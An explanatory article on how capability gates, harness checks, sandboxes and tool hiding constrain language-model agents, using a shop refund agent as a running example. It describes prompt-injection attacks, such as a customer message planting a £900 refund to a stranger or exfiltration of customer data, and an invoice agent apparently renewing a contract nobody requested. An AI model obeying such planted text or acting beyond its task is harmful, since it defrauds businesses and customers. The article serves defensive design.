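# How capability gates decide which skills a language model may use

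## Why does a language model that can act need a gate?

A capability gate is ordinary software that stands between a language model and the actions the model can set off. A language model only takes in text and produces text. When a product built on one moves money or deletes a file, other software has found a request in the model's output and carried it out. The gate checks the request before the other software carries it out, and allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) dates the turn towards such checks to 2024–2026, though the ideas come from the computer security of the 1970s and 1980s.

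The word "capability" has two meanings that matter here. In writing about AI, it usually means something a system can do well. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), uses it this way in the phrase "reusable procedural capabilities". Computer security has an older meaning. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket", which proves that whoever presents it has a right to use the object it names. Because gates deal in permissions, "capability" below always means a permission to cause one kind of effect on stated resources, such as refunding one particular order. Being good at something is called competence, so a model can be highly competent at writing refund emails but have no capability to send one.

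### The agent loop

Engineers call the software around the model a harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness controls, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back to it and when a run may stop.

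Suppose an online shop runs a support agent with three tools, each a single function the agent can ask to have run. The first looks up an order by its number. The second issues a refund, and needs an order number, an amount and a destination account. The third sends an email from the shop's address. A member of staff tells the agent to deal with the morning's customer messages. That person is the principal, the party on whose authority the agent makes its calls. One message is from a customer whose £30 kettle, order 4417, arrived broken.

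The harness first builds the context, which is all the text the model will receive. The context contains the shop's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the staff member's request and the customer's message. The model outputs a tool call with the name of the lookup tool and 4417 as the argument value. The harness detects the call, runs the lookup and appends the result (one kettle, £30, paid by card) to the context. It then runs the model again on the longer context, and the model outputs a call to refund £30 for order 4417 to the buyer's card. The harness runs that call too and appends the confirmation. The next round produces an email to the buyer. The round after that produces a short report to the staff member with no tool call in it, which ends the loop. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes much the same cycle for its own harness, which also condenses the context before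 the next round if it has grown past a threshold.

The model never calls the payment system itself. The harness receives each refund request before running it, and ordinary code can refuse the request at that point (a gate can also act at other points in the loop). Everything the agent reads, whatever its source, enters the same context as the shop's instructions.

A skill is bigger than a tool. It is a reusable package of instructions, often with scripts and tools, for one kind of task. The shop's refund skill might hold the returns rules, the steps for checking a claim against them and a script that works out partial refunds. Jiang and colleagues define a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a procedure, a condition for when it has finished, and an interface through which the agent or another program can call it. (They call the procedure a "policy", but in discussions of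 gates that word means the rules a gate applies.) They compare a tool to a system call and a skill to a library routine. A library routine may bundle many steps, but it reaches the disk or the network only through system calls. Similarly, the refund skill moves no money until the agent calls the refund tool or the skill's own script reaches the payment service directly.

*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) comes close to making a gate part of the definition of a harness. Under its definition, a harness must have a loop, a tool interface, active management of the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. Macedo argues that without such a control, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reported, and nobody can contain it. But the requirement is weak because limits count as controls. A cap on the number of rounds would seem to satisfy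 it, even if every refund the model proposed went through.

### Prompt injection

Suppose the message about the kettle also contains a paragraph telling whatever software reads the inbox to refund £900 to an account unrelated to order 4417. The harness puts this paragraph into the context along with everything else, and the model's next output may well be a refund call with those values. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to make a model act for them by planting instructions in content it reads. The attacker can do this through the shop's contact form, without a password or access to the shop's systems.

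Current language models don't enforce a firm boundary between a developer's instructions and untrusted content in the same prompt. A model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the tokens so far, whichever part they came from. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C faults developers for combining the two and then treating the response as though a firm boundary had separated them. David C accepts that labeling each part makes attacks harder, but the labels are also tokens, so they don't enforce a boundary either.

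Programmers have faced a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to address databases. In a SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of SQL into a web form, perhaps in the surname box. A careless program pastes the fragment into its own command, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a blank for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure before filling in the blank, so it can treat what goes there only as a surname. Narisetty and colleagues group SQL injection with buffer overflows and cross-site scripting, older attacks in which a computer likewise lets an attacker's data control what it does. They conclude that changing the structure succeeded against these attacks where trying to recognise malicious input failed.

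That fix does not carry over to language models. It relies on SQL's grammar, which lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, so a prompt has no slot that would mark a customer's message as data. "Please refund the full amount" is the same sentence whether a manager writes it as an order or a customer writes it as a plea, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

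David C thinks it is dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection because the comparison leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix. Narisetty and colleagues keep the comparison and conclude that if the model cannot separate instructions from data, something outside it must. Both still recommend deterministic safeguards around the model, meaning code that gives the same answer to a given request however persuasive the text in the model's context is.

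The evidence that Narisetty and colleagues collect gives little reason to expect that better training will make the problem too rare to matter, although it is more mixed than they allow. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences that work on the model or its input, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% against most of them. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since superseded, are much better. Under adaptive attack in coding tasks, the success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues interpret these figures as a failure probability that climbs towards certainty, which slightly overstates the case. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of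 the time, so some of the test cases must be much harder to break than others. But the shop cannot know which of its own cases are the hard ones, and an attacker can easily send a hundred messages.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, assumes that injection will sometimes work, and so puts the harness and the tools inside the trust boundary and the model outside it, as an untrusted parser of text that an attacker may have written. The security problem is then what the harness does with a bad tool call. One advantage of this framing is that the cause of the bad call doesn't matter. A planted paragraph and a backdoor hidden in the model's weights both reach the harness as a refund call with the wrong values, and the same could be said of an innocent decimal-point error. David C advises designers to judge the possible damage by imagining that the attacker has direct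 access to the tools. For the support agent, that means a stranger who can issue refunds and use the shop's email account.

### The confused deputy

Security researchers had a name for this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write to any file in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

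The compiler's code had no ordinary bug. Hardy traces the loss to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user's and its own, with no way to specify which one a given write should use. In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro define a deputy as a program that has to manage authority from several sources, and a confused deputy as one that someone has manipulated into using its authority inappropriately. They use the term ambient authority for the kind the compiler had, which a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens when the right sort of person walks up.

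The support agent is in the same position as the compiler. The shop lets it refund any order, and a customer's message supplies the details. If the harness attaches the shop's payment credentials to every well-formed refund call, a £900 refund to a stranger goes out with the same authority as a £30 refund to the customer who bought the kettle.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities instead. A capability both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it, so the compiler would hold one for its statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give the compiler. In the shop, the equivalent might be a capability to refund up to £30 on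 order 4417 to the card used for payment, so that a call made under it could not send the money to another account.

However, a language model is only partly like the compiler, and David C describes it as an "inherently confusable deputy". Once the compiler could specify which authority to use, it would specify the right one every time, because its code was fixed. A model that holds a narrow capability for order 4417 and a broad one for refunds in general may use the broad one, for the same reason that it proposed the £900 refund. Capabilities protect the shop only if software outside the model decides which of them are available for the current task.

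### Older rules for newer gates

Narisetty and colleagues trace today's gates back to design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. The best known is least privilege, which means that every program should run with only the permissions its job requires. An agent that only answers questions about delivery dates needs the order lookup and perhaps the email tool. Without a refund tool, it can't issue refunds, even if it follows instructions in a planted paragraph.

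Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. The shop's gate must check the fortieth refund of the morning just as it checked the first, and Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval. They also wanted a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. This is difficult with an agent because every call comes from the model, no matter whose words prompted it.

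A gate that uses default deny, also called "fail-safe defaults", refuses whatever its rules do not expressly permit. This makes mistakes in the rules easier to notice. If the shop forgets to permit refunds to gift cards, a customer complains and someone fixes the rule. If the shop instead lists forbidden destinations and leaves one out, money goes missing and perhaps nobody notices for months.

The idea that holds these together is slightly older. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force, which needed people with different security clearances to share one computer. Keeping outsiders away was no help against a malicious user who had every right to log in. The report's answer was the reference monitor, the notion that the system validates every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what that user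 or program may do. Anderson set three requirements for a mechanism that puts this into practice:

- It must be tamper proof, since a check that an attacker can alter is worth nothing. For the shop, this means that the refund rules live somewhere the agent cannot write to.
- It must always be invoked. If some program can skip the check, that program has become part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same requirements. A refund skill whose script reaches the payment service with its own copy of the credentials is such a program.
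- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied the last of these requirements in faulting GCOS III, an operating system of the day, partly because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to examine. The same requirement is a reason against having another language model judge each refund, since nobody can analyse such a model completely. Narisetty and colleagues also point out that a model that screens for injections is open to injection itself.

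Even a monitor that meets all three requirements can approve the £900 refund. Anderson assumes that the system has correctly identified each user, and the monitor then checks what that user may do. In the shop, the system correctly identifies the principal as a member of staff, and staff may issue refunds. But somebody else supplied the amount and the account, and the rule "the support agent may issue refunds" gives the monitor nothing to compare them with.

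## What can a gate check, and where does it sit?

The rule "the support agent may issue refunds" covers only who is asking and for which tool. A gate can take more into account. In its general form it is a function with five inputs and three possible outputs:

gate(principal, skill or tool, arguments, state, provenance) → allow, deny or ask

For the £900 refund, the principal is the member of staff who started the agent. The tool is the refund tool, and the arguments are order 4417, £900 and a stranger's account. The state includes the calls the agent has already made in this run and what the shop's systems currently hold, such as the £30 the buyer paid and the total refunded so far today. Provenance records where a piece of data came from and how far the shop trusts that source. Here it would show that the amount and the account both came from a customer's message. "Ask" refers the call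 to a person.

Published designs differ in which inputs they use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses all five and adds the scope that the user delegated for the task. It also treats the principal as a chain, since a call may come from a sub-agent that another agent started on a person's behalf. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a specification from Uchibeke's own company in which the inputs are the tool call, the agent's signed credential and the policy. The same inputs must always produce the same decision, and a missing credential or policy means denial. Uchibeke's argument for this consistency assumes that the rules consult no external state. But the sample credential caps payments at $25,000 a day, and a gate can't enforce a daily cap without a running total. The total must therefore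 be an input too, so two identical refund calls may get different decisions at different times of day.

The order of the rules also matters. In the *Agentao* (2026) harness, a permission function returns allow, prompt or deny. It first denies any call that a hard rule counts as unsafe, and in read-only mode it then denies anything that is not a read. Later permissive rules cannot reverse either denial.

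### Eight things to test

The table gives one rule for the support agent under each dimension that a gate can test, and compares it with the £900 refund.

| What the gate tests | A rule for the support agent | Does it stop the £900 refund? |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of effect (read, write, execute, send) | The agent may read orders, issue refunds and send email, but may not run code | No, refunds are a permitted effect |
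| Resource scope | Only orders whose buyers wrote in this morning | No, order 4417 qualifies |
| Argument value | No more than the price paid, and only to the card used for payment | Yes, on both counts |
| The user's own entitlements | No more than the staff member could refund without the agent | Only if that person's limit is below £900 |
| Account state | The order is paid for, under 60 days old and not yet refunded | No |
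| Order of steps | The agent must look up an order before refunding it | No, it has done so |
| Budget | Refunds may total £2,000 a day | Not until the third attempt |
| Trust in what the agent has read | No refund destination may come from a customer's message | Yes |

Most of these rules let the refund through, although each is sensible. Even a rule that checks argument values can miss it. Uchibeke's sample refund policy checks the amount against a limit per transaction, and the currency and reason code each against a list. It doesn't check the destination, and a limit high enough for the shop's most expensive goods may well be above £900. The rule in the table works because it compares the arguments with the shop's own record of the order.

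That comparison is reliable only if the record is correct. If the agent can also change the payment card on an order, a planted instruction could make it change the card and then issue the refund. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) includes a rule that makes two permissions mutually exclusive. With it, the shop could let an agent change an order's card or refund the order, but never both in the same run. AgentCap's gate also checks that required earlier steps have been completed and where sensitive arguments came from, and it issues a short-lived token with a fixed budget for each request it approves.

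The entitlement rule stops staff from using the agent to get around the shop's limits on them. Without it, a junior employee with a £100 refund limit could refund £500 by asking the agent to do it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes a design in which the owner of the data sets a ceiling, and the policy for a particular agent can lower that ceiling but never raise it.

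A budget needs a rule for calls that fail. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorization rules that depend on earlier calls, an approved attempt counts against the quota even if the tool then fails and the outcome is unknown. This seems right for refunds, since a payment request that times out may still have gone through.

A call can satisfy all eight rules and still fall outside the task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices, notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be acceptable, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract. *Agenra* acknowledges more generally that the monitor cannot enforce a requirement that the policy leaves out.

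### Permissions that are dangerous together

Suppose the shop takes away the refund tool, so the agent can only read customers' messages, look up orders and send email. An attacker could still use a paragraph planted in a message to make the agent look up other people's orders and email their names and addresses to the attacker. Each of these calls is ordinary, because looking up orders and sending email are the agent's job.

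In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) named the combination behind this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of them stops the theft. Without the order lookup, the agent has no customer records to give away. Without messages from strangers, an outsider cannot plant the instruction, and without email, the agent cannot send the addresses outside the shop. A gate that checks each permission separately will allow all three, so the rule has to cover the combination.

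The third part covers more than email. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request can carry data out, even one that only loads an image, because the requested address can contain the stolen text. People also assemble the trifecta by accident. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers, none of whom can check what the others provide. A single tool server can also supply all three parts, as one for the code-hosting site GitHub did.

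Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, which in practice usually means that a person approves its actions.

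A harness could implement the rule with three flags. It turns on A when text from an outsider enters the context, and B when private data enters the context or the agent gains access to a sensitive system. C is on while the agent has a tool that changes something or sends something out. If the next step would leave all three on, the harness asks a person first. A and B stay on for the rest of the session because the text remains in the context, but the harness can turn off C by withdrawing tools. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web without private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

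Meta offers three repairs for an email assistant with all three properties, and some suit the shop better than others. First, the assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, but the shop's inbox is there to receive mail from strangers. Second, it could work without private data, but then it could answer only general questions. Third, it could write only to trusted recipients, or send a message only after a person has checked the draft. The shop could automate this third repair by allowing email only to buyers' addresses, but it would also have to limit the lookup tool to the sender's own orders while the agent handles a message. Otherwise, an attacker who is also a buyer could have other customers' details sent to their own address.

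In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the Rule of Two because the trifecta covers only data theft, while the rule's "changing state" also covers other harms. He later objected that Meta's diagram marked A and C together as safe. An agent that reads strangers' messages and sends email, but has no access to orders, could still send fraudulent messages from the shop's address. Meta says that designs that satisfy the rule can fail, for example when a user approves a warning without reading it.

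The Rule of Two is also crude because it counts kinds of access and ignores how much data has moved. Surapani and colleagues rated existing mechanisms against seven requirements for authorizing agents. The mechanisms did worst at limiting the combined effect of individually permitted calls, where no family of mechanisms earned more than a "partial". These ratings are the reviewers' own judgements, but they fit how products have dealt with the trifecta so far, by cutting off one part of it. In a June 2026 post, included in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (2026), Willison praises OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which uses fixed rules to restrict outgoing network requests. OpenAI says that planted instructions can still reach the model in this mode and make its answers wrong.

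### Competence is a separate matter

A shop choosing a model for its agent will also want to know whether the model is good enough at the work. ABI-Core's *Capability Matching*, part of the documentation for a framework for building agents, uses "capability" in this sense. It scores tasks and models from 0 to 1 on the same seven abilities: code generation, tool usage, reasoning, planning, structured output, coherence over long contexts and instruction following. The match between a task and a model is

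score = 1 − Σ w · max(0, required − provided) / Σ w

where w is the weight of each ability and the sums run over the abilities that the task requires. Only shortfalls lower the score, so a model gets no credit for being better than the task demands.

Suppose handling refunds requires 0.9 in tool usage, 0.8 in structured output and 0.9 in instruction following, with weights of 3, 1 and 2. A small model provides 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, so it falls short only in tool usage, by 0.1, and scores 1 − (3 × 0.1)/6 = 0.95. A larger model provides 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so it falls short only in instruction following, by 0.3, and scores 1 − (2 × 0.3)/6 = 0.90. The small model scores higher, and the larger one's reasoning ability makes no difference because the task does not require reasoning. ABI-Core has released the matching code and a tool for measuring models, but has not yet connected either to its agents.

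A score like this could reasonably decide which model gets the refund skill, but it can't replace a permission. None of the seven numbers depends on who is asking or whose order it is. A model with excellent tool usage will also produce a correctly formed call for the £900 refund. The scores are also averages over ordinary test questions, while an attacker looks for inputs on which the model fails. Even for ordinary questions, the scores are quite uncertain. ABI-Core repeats each test question and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the success rate. In its example, the limit is 40 repetitions, and a model that succeeds in all 40 has a lower bound of about 0.91.

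### Where the gate can sit

Like Mellafe Zuvic, *ToolFence* (2026) assumes that planted text can influence which tool and arguments the model chooses, but cannot influence the controller between the model and the tools. Whether this assumption holds depends on where the shop puts its rules.

| Place | What a rule there can draw on | What a planted instruction can influence |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The whole context, as text | The call, and whether the model obeys the rule |
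| Model weights | The whole context and the habits of training | The call, and whether the model obeys the rule |
| Harness | The call, the run so far and any provenance records | The call |
| Tool server | The call and the credential that comes with it | The arguments, which arrive under a valid credential |
| Operating-system sandbox | Files, processes and network connections | What programs attempt within the limits |

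A rule in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, is a request to the model. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured how often three models break such rules. Each model chose a tool for each of 200 requests worded to steer it towards a forbidden one, for instance by saying the sender was the chief financial officer. With no rule in the prompt, the models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of cases. When the prompt listed every permitted tool and forbade the rest, the rate fell to 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

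These are small models, well behind the best current ones, and the test forced them to call some tool every time. Uppala also gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy and let them decline. With the same kind of prompt, Haiku made no call in 99% of these cases, so its 11.5% rate in the main test probably overstates how often it would break the rule in normal use. Still, every model broke the rule at least once in the main test, and an attacker can try repeatedly.

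Training can put the rule into the model's weights instead. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, fine-tuned models to answer or refuse according to the job title attached to each request. On their synthetic company data, the two best models that wrote their own answers were right 85.3% of the time, but they granted 30% and 31% of the requests they should have refused. Models that only classified requests did somewhat better. One of these resisted misleading openings, such as a false claim to be the chief executive, 70% of the time, and 87% after training on similar examples. Adding or changing a role requires retraining. *SudoLM* (2024) trains a model to release privileged knowledge only when the prompt contains a secret key. But *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) explains that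 anyone who can fine-tune a model with this kind of lock can teach it the locked behaviour without knowing the key.

In the harness, ordinary code makes the decision, and it has more information than any other place outside the model because the harness built the context and ran every earlier call. For example, the harness can record that an account number came from a customer's message, which a service further away usually cannot do. The harness protects against misuse only if the agent cannot change the rules or grant approvals, as *Agenra* requires. Otherwise, a planted instruction could get the agent to edit the policy before making the call. The call must also pass through the harness. If the harness approves "run the refund script" and the script contacts the payment service directly, the harness has checked only the script's name, not what it does.

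A gate at the tool server covers calls from any harness that uses that server. Uppala's solution is a proxy of this kind, which lists only the tools an agent's role permits and checks the role again when a call arrives. This reduces the rate of forbidden calls to zero by construction, whichever model is in use. However, the proxy grants access by subject area, such as payments or analytics, so an agent allowed to use payment tools could still issue the £900 refund.

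Surapani and colleagues follow one attack past gates in different places. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. A gate in the harness that tracks provenance can refuse the email because the request to send it came from an invitation, while the user asked only for a summary. A wrapper around the email tool has the recipient's address but no record of the invitation, so it cannot distinguish this message from one the user wanted. The email service receives a valid credential and an external address. Unless the call also carries information about the task, the service must either refuse all external email or let this message out. However, it can refuse calls that bypass the harness. This is reasoning about a single example, not an experiment, but it is plausible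 that gates closer to the model have more information about the task and gates closer to what an action affects have more power to stop it.

An operating-system sandbox limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. These limits don't depend on the model's behaviour, and they still apply to a script that the harness can no longer track. But Uchibeke notes that sandboxes do not enforce spending limits or lists of approved recipients, and do not stop a legitimate-looking request with malicious values. If the agent may connect to the payment service, the sandbox cannot block the £900 refund while allowing the £30 one.

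OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, and Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers. For the shop, the payment service would reject any refund above the price paid or to a different card. The harness would also check where the amount and the account came from. A sandbox would block the refund skill's script from contacting the payment service directly, so its refunds would have to go through the harness too.

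## Is it enough to hide a skill from the model?

The gate rules described so far act on a call that the model has already made. An exposure gate acts earlier, while the harness is building the context, by leaving out skills and tools that the agent should not use. For example, it can omit the refund tool's description when a task involves only delivery dates.

Designers hide tools partly because models choose more reliably from a short list, and partly for security. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) makes the security case by treating each visible tool as temporary authority. If a tool for forwarding email is visible while the agent summarises an attacker's message, the whole defence depends on the model refusing to use it. Hiding the tool removes that dependence only if the harness or the tool server also rejects any call to it.

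### Hiding skills that cannot run

Wix, a website-building platform, runs an exposure gate in Helpmate, its customer-care assistant. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (Ashkenazi, Kloz and Ulianchenko, 2026) describes how the gate handles ten skills related to domains, the web addresses of customers' sites.

Suppose three users each ask to connect a domain. One already has a domain connected, one is on a free plan that doesn't include the feature, and one doesn't own the site. A semantic matcher first checks whether each message is about domains, without looking at the account. All three messages match, so all ten domain skills become candidates. Ordinary code then reads each account's state and removes every skill that could not finish, including, for all three users, the skill for connecting a domain. Finally, the model starts one of the remaining skills, answers from the help articles or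 replies with a question.

For a message m, the set of skills that the model sees is

V(m) = { s ∈ C(m) : ¬Eₛ(x) }

Here C(m) is the set of candidate skills. It contains all ten skills if the message m is about domains and none otherwise. The account state that the gate reads for skill s is x, and Eₛ(x) is true if at least one of that skill's exit conditions holds. An exit condition is a check inside the skill that makes it stop before completing its job. Wix's engineers copied these existing conditions into the gate, so they did not have to predict which skills would be useful to whom.

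A skill that the gate removes would have stopped anyway, provided that the gate and the skill apply equivalent checks and both use sufficiently fresh account data. If Wix starts to let free accounts connect domains and updates the skill but not the gate, the gate will hide a skill that works. This also happens if a user upgrades and the gate reads an old record of their plan. A change in the meaning of a database field can also make their checks disagree. Such faults may be hard to notice, because a user who never sees the skill gets no error message to report. Ashkenazi and colleagues recommend running the gate and the skill on the same test accounts before every release, and watching for sudden changes in how often the gate removes each skill. They leave it to each product whether the gate should show or hide a skill when it cannot read the account.

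The guarantee also applies in only one direction. A skill that passes the gate has no known obstacle, but it may still fail for another reason, or the user may not want it.

Between 9 June and 10 July 2026, Helpmate received 756,641 messages, of which 174,927 were about domains. Each of these had ten candidate skills, which made 1,749,270 pairs of a message and a skill. The gate removed 59.4% of the pairs, or about six skills per message. The removal rate for individual skills ranged from 28.1% to 94.1%.

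Removing a skill changes the outcome only if the model might otherwise have chosen it. To test this, Ashkenazi and colleagues took the first 1,000 conversations in which a skill matched the topic, failed a check and did not start, and replayed them with all ten skills visible. In 78 of them, the model chose a skill that the gate would have blocked. They warn against applying this 7.8% to all of Helpmate's traffic, most of which is not about domains. But the selection seems to have excluded few conversations about domains, since the gate removed one of the ten skills for 94.1% of matched messages.

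The replay ran each conversation once and did not execute the chosen skills. If the skills had run, their own exit conditions would have stopped them, and the user would have reached a dead end. In this system, the gate mainly spares people a wasted conversation. The check that keeps a stranger from changing the domain of someone else's site must still run inside the skill or the service behind it, and the authors warn against hiding skills as a replacement for access control at execution.

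### A skill that can run may still be dangerous

Wix's gate checks whether a skill can run. In the shop, order 4417 is paid for and not yet refunded, so a gate like this would show the refund skill to a model that has just read the planted paragraph. *ToolMenuBench* (2026), a benchmark for ways of shortening tool lists, defines state-aware filtering as showing every tool whose preconditions hold, and warns that such a tool may still be risky or premature.

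Iyer and Babu tested how much protection different filters give. Their synthetic benchmark has 100 tools and 80 tasks designed to make a dangerous tool look attractive. The attacker uses an email or a file to request a high-risk action, such as sending data outside the organisation. A scripted agent replaces the language model and obeys the attacker whenever the necessary tool is visible. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent calls that tool.

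| Tools the agent sees | Risky tools visible per step, on average | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those whose preconditions hold | 1.51 | 75% |
| Those needed for the next step towards the goal | 0.20 | 25% |
| The same, with authorization for risky tools | 0.18 | 0% |

The keyword filter hid most of the risky tools but stopped none of the attacks, so showing the model fewer tools does not necessarily make it safer. The last row shows Iyer and Babu's own method, which labels each tool by risk and hides a risky tool until a trusted step has recorded a particular fact, such as that the user has confirmed an email's recipient. If no trusted step can establish the fact, the tool stays hidden and the system asks a person for help.

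The zero follows from the design, since the scripted agent cannot call an absent tool. Iyer and Babu also ran seven language models with the last two filters, and every model scored exactly 25% with the first and 0% with the second. These identical scores reflect the test more than the models, because the dangerous tool was visible in a quarter of the tasks and the test forced the model to choose a tool where the interface allowed it.

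The zero holds only if the software that serves the tools treats the visible list as the complete list of tools the agent can call, and an attacker's text cannot set the facts that count as authorization. If the body of an email can mark its own recipient as confirmed, the protection fails. Iyer and Babu also exclude from their scope bad arguments to a tool that the agent may legitimately use. Once a manager has approved a refund for the broken kettle, the refund tool becomes visible, and the method does not check whether the call is for £30 or £900.

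### Unseen and refused

OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), a June entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a server that hid restricted tools but still ran them when called. The server, mcp-server-kubernetes, lets agents manage Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run an organisation's software. It had three settings for restricting the available tools, for instance to read-only ones. It applied these settings when a client requested the list of tools, but not when a client called one, so any client that knew a hidden tool's name could run it. The entry rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity and describes the control as "effectively cosmetic". Version 3.6.0 fixed the flaw.

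The caller in such a case may be another program with access to the server or the agent itself. A planted instruction can mention a tool that the harness has hidden, and models sometimes produce names that nobody has shown them. In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) gave ten models 60 prompts each that were meant to provoke faulty calls. When the models wrote their calls as free text for other software to parse, they named a nonexistent tool 34 times. When the provider's interface steered them towards the listed tools, they made this mistake three times, all by the two weakest open-weight models. Such an interface reduces the problem, but the harness still has to check the name.

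The harness needs to check each call against the tools it has made available at that moment, rather than against the full registry. Suppose the shop has hidden its refund tool. A check against the full registry would stop a call to an invented tool for deleting customers, but it would let through a call to the refund tool, because that tool is real. In Iyer's scripted trials, a check against the full registry stopped every invented name and let through every call to a real tool that the gate had hidden.

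Iyer argues that a gate cannot reject an invented tool, because it has no record of that tool's risks or permissions. This is true only if the harness runs any call that no rule forbids. Under default deny, a call to an unknown tool fails for the same reason as a call to a hidden one. Iyer accepts that such a strict harness already does the necessary check.

Names can also be ambiguous. If a harness merges tools from several Model Context Protocol servers into one list, two tools can have the same name. When Iyer gave the ten models a merged list, they made 154 faulty calls. In 52 of these, equally trusted servers used the same tool name, and in 62 a less trusted server used the name of a trusted server's tool. So a permission to delete files has to specify the server as well as the tool. Otherwise the harness may approve the trusted tool and run the other one.

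The July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) lets a server list only the tools that the caller's credentials allow. Uppala's proxy filters the list this way and checks again when a tool is called, a check that mcp-server-kubernetes lacked.

If refusing calls provides the protection, hiding tools may still help with ordinary requests, but Uppala's results there are mixed. When no permitted tool could do the job, Qwen 2.5 7B correctly made no call in 86% of cases with a filtered list, compared with 35% when it saw every tool and a written list of the permitted ones. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 13% to 29%. On legitimate requests, however, Qwen's success rate fell from 60.7% to 48.6%, while Llama's rose slightly. The proxy refused none of these legitimate calls, so the filtered list must have changed the model's choices in some other way.

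### Learning a role

Skilder, a commercial product, combines hiding with refusal. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), who work for the company that makes Skilder, present its design and a test of it in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

A Skilder agent starts with four general tools and none of the organisation's own. The first fetches a catalogue of roles, such as "Tier 1 Support". The second lets the agent learn a role, which gives it the role's instructions and unlocks the role's tools. The third asks the server to run a tool, and the server refuses if the tool doesn't belong to a role the agent has learned. The fourth is for feedback. An agent can learn more roles during a conversation, but only from a set that the operator fixed at the start. A support agent may be able to add the fraud role when a billing question turns suspicious, but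 it cannot add the administrator role if that role is outside the set, whatever the user says.

The test covered 13 scenarios and six models, with ten trials per model in most scenarios and five in the last three. It compared Skilder with a flat list, in which the model sees all 15 tools from the start, and with a multi-agent design, in which a coordinator passes work to specialist agents with their own tools. The tools returned invented data, and a simulated authorization layer copied Skilder's rules, so the results apply to the design and may not carry over to the live product.

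The agent has to find and learn a role before it can do any work, and some models are bad at this. On four ordinary support tasks, agents with the flat list passed 229 of 240 trials and agents using Skilder passed 198. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.5 each passed all 40 trials with Skilder. But Qwen 3.5 122B fell from 31 passes with the flat list to 19 with Skilder, and Ministral 3 14B fell from 39 to 22, mostly because they did not complete the discovery steps.

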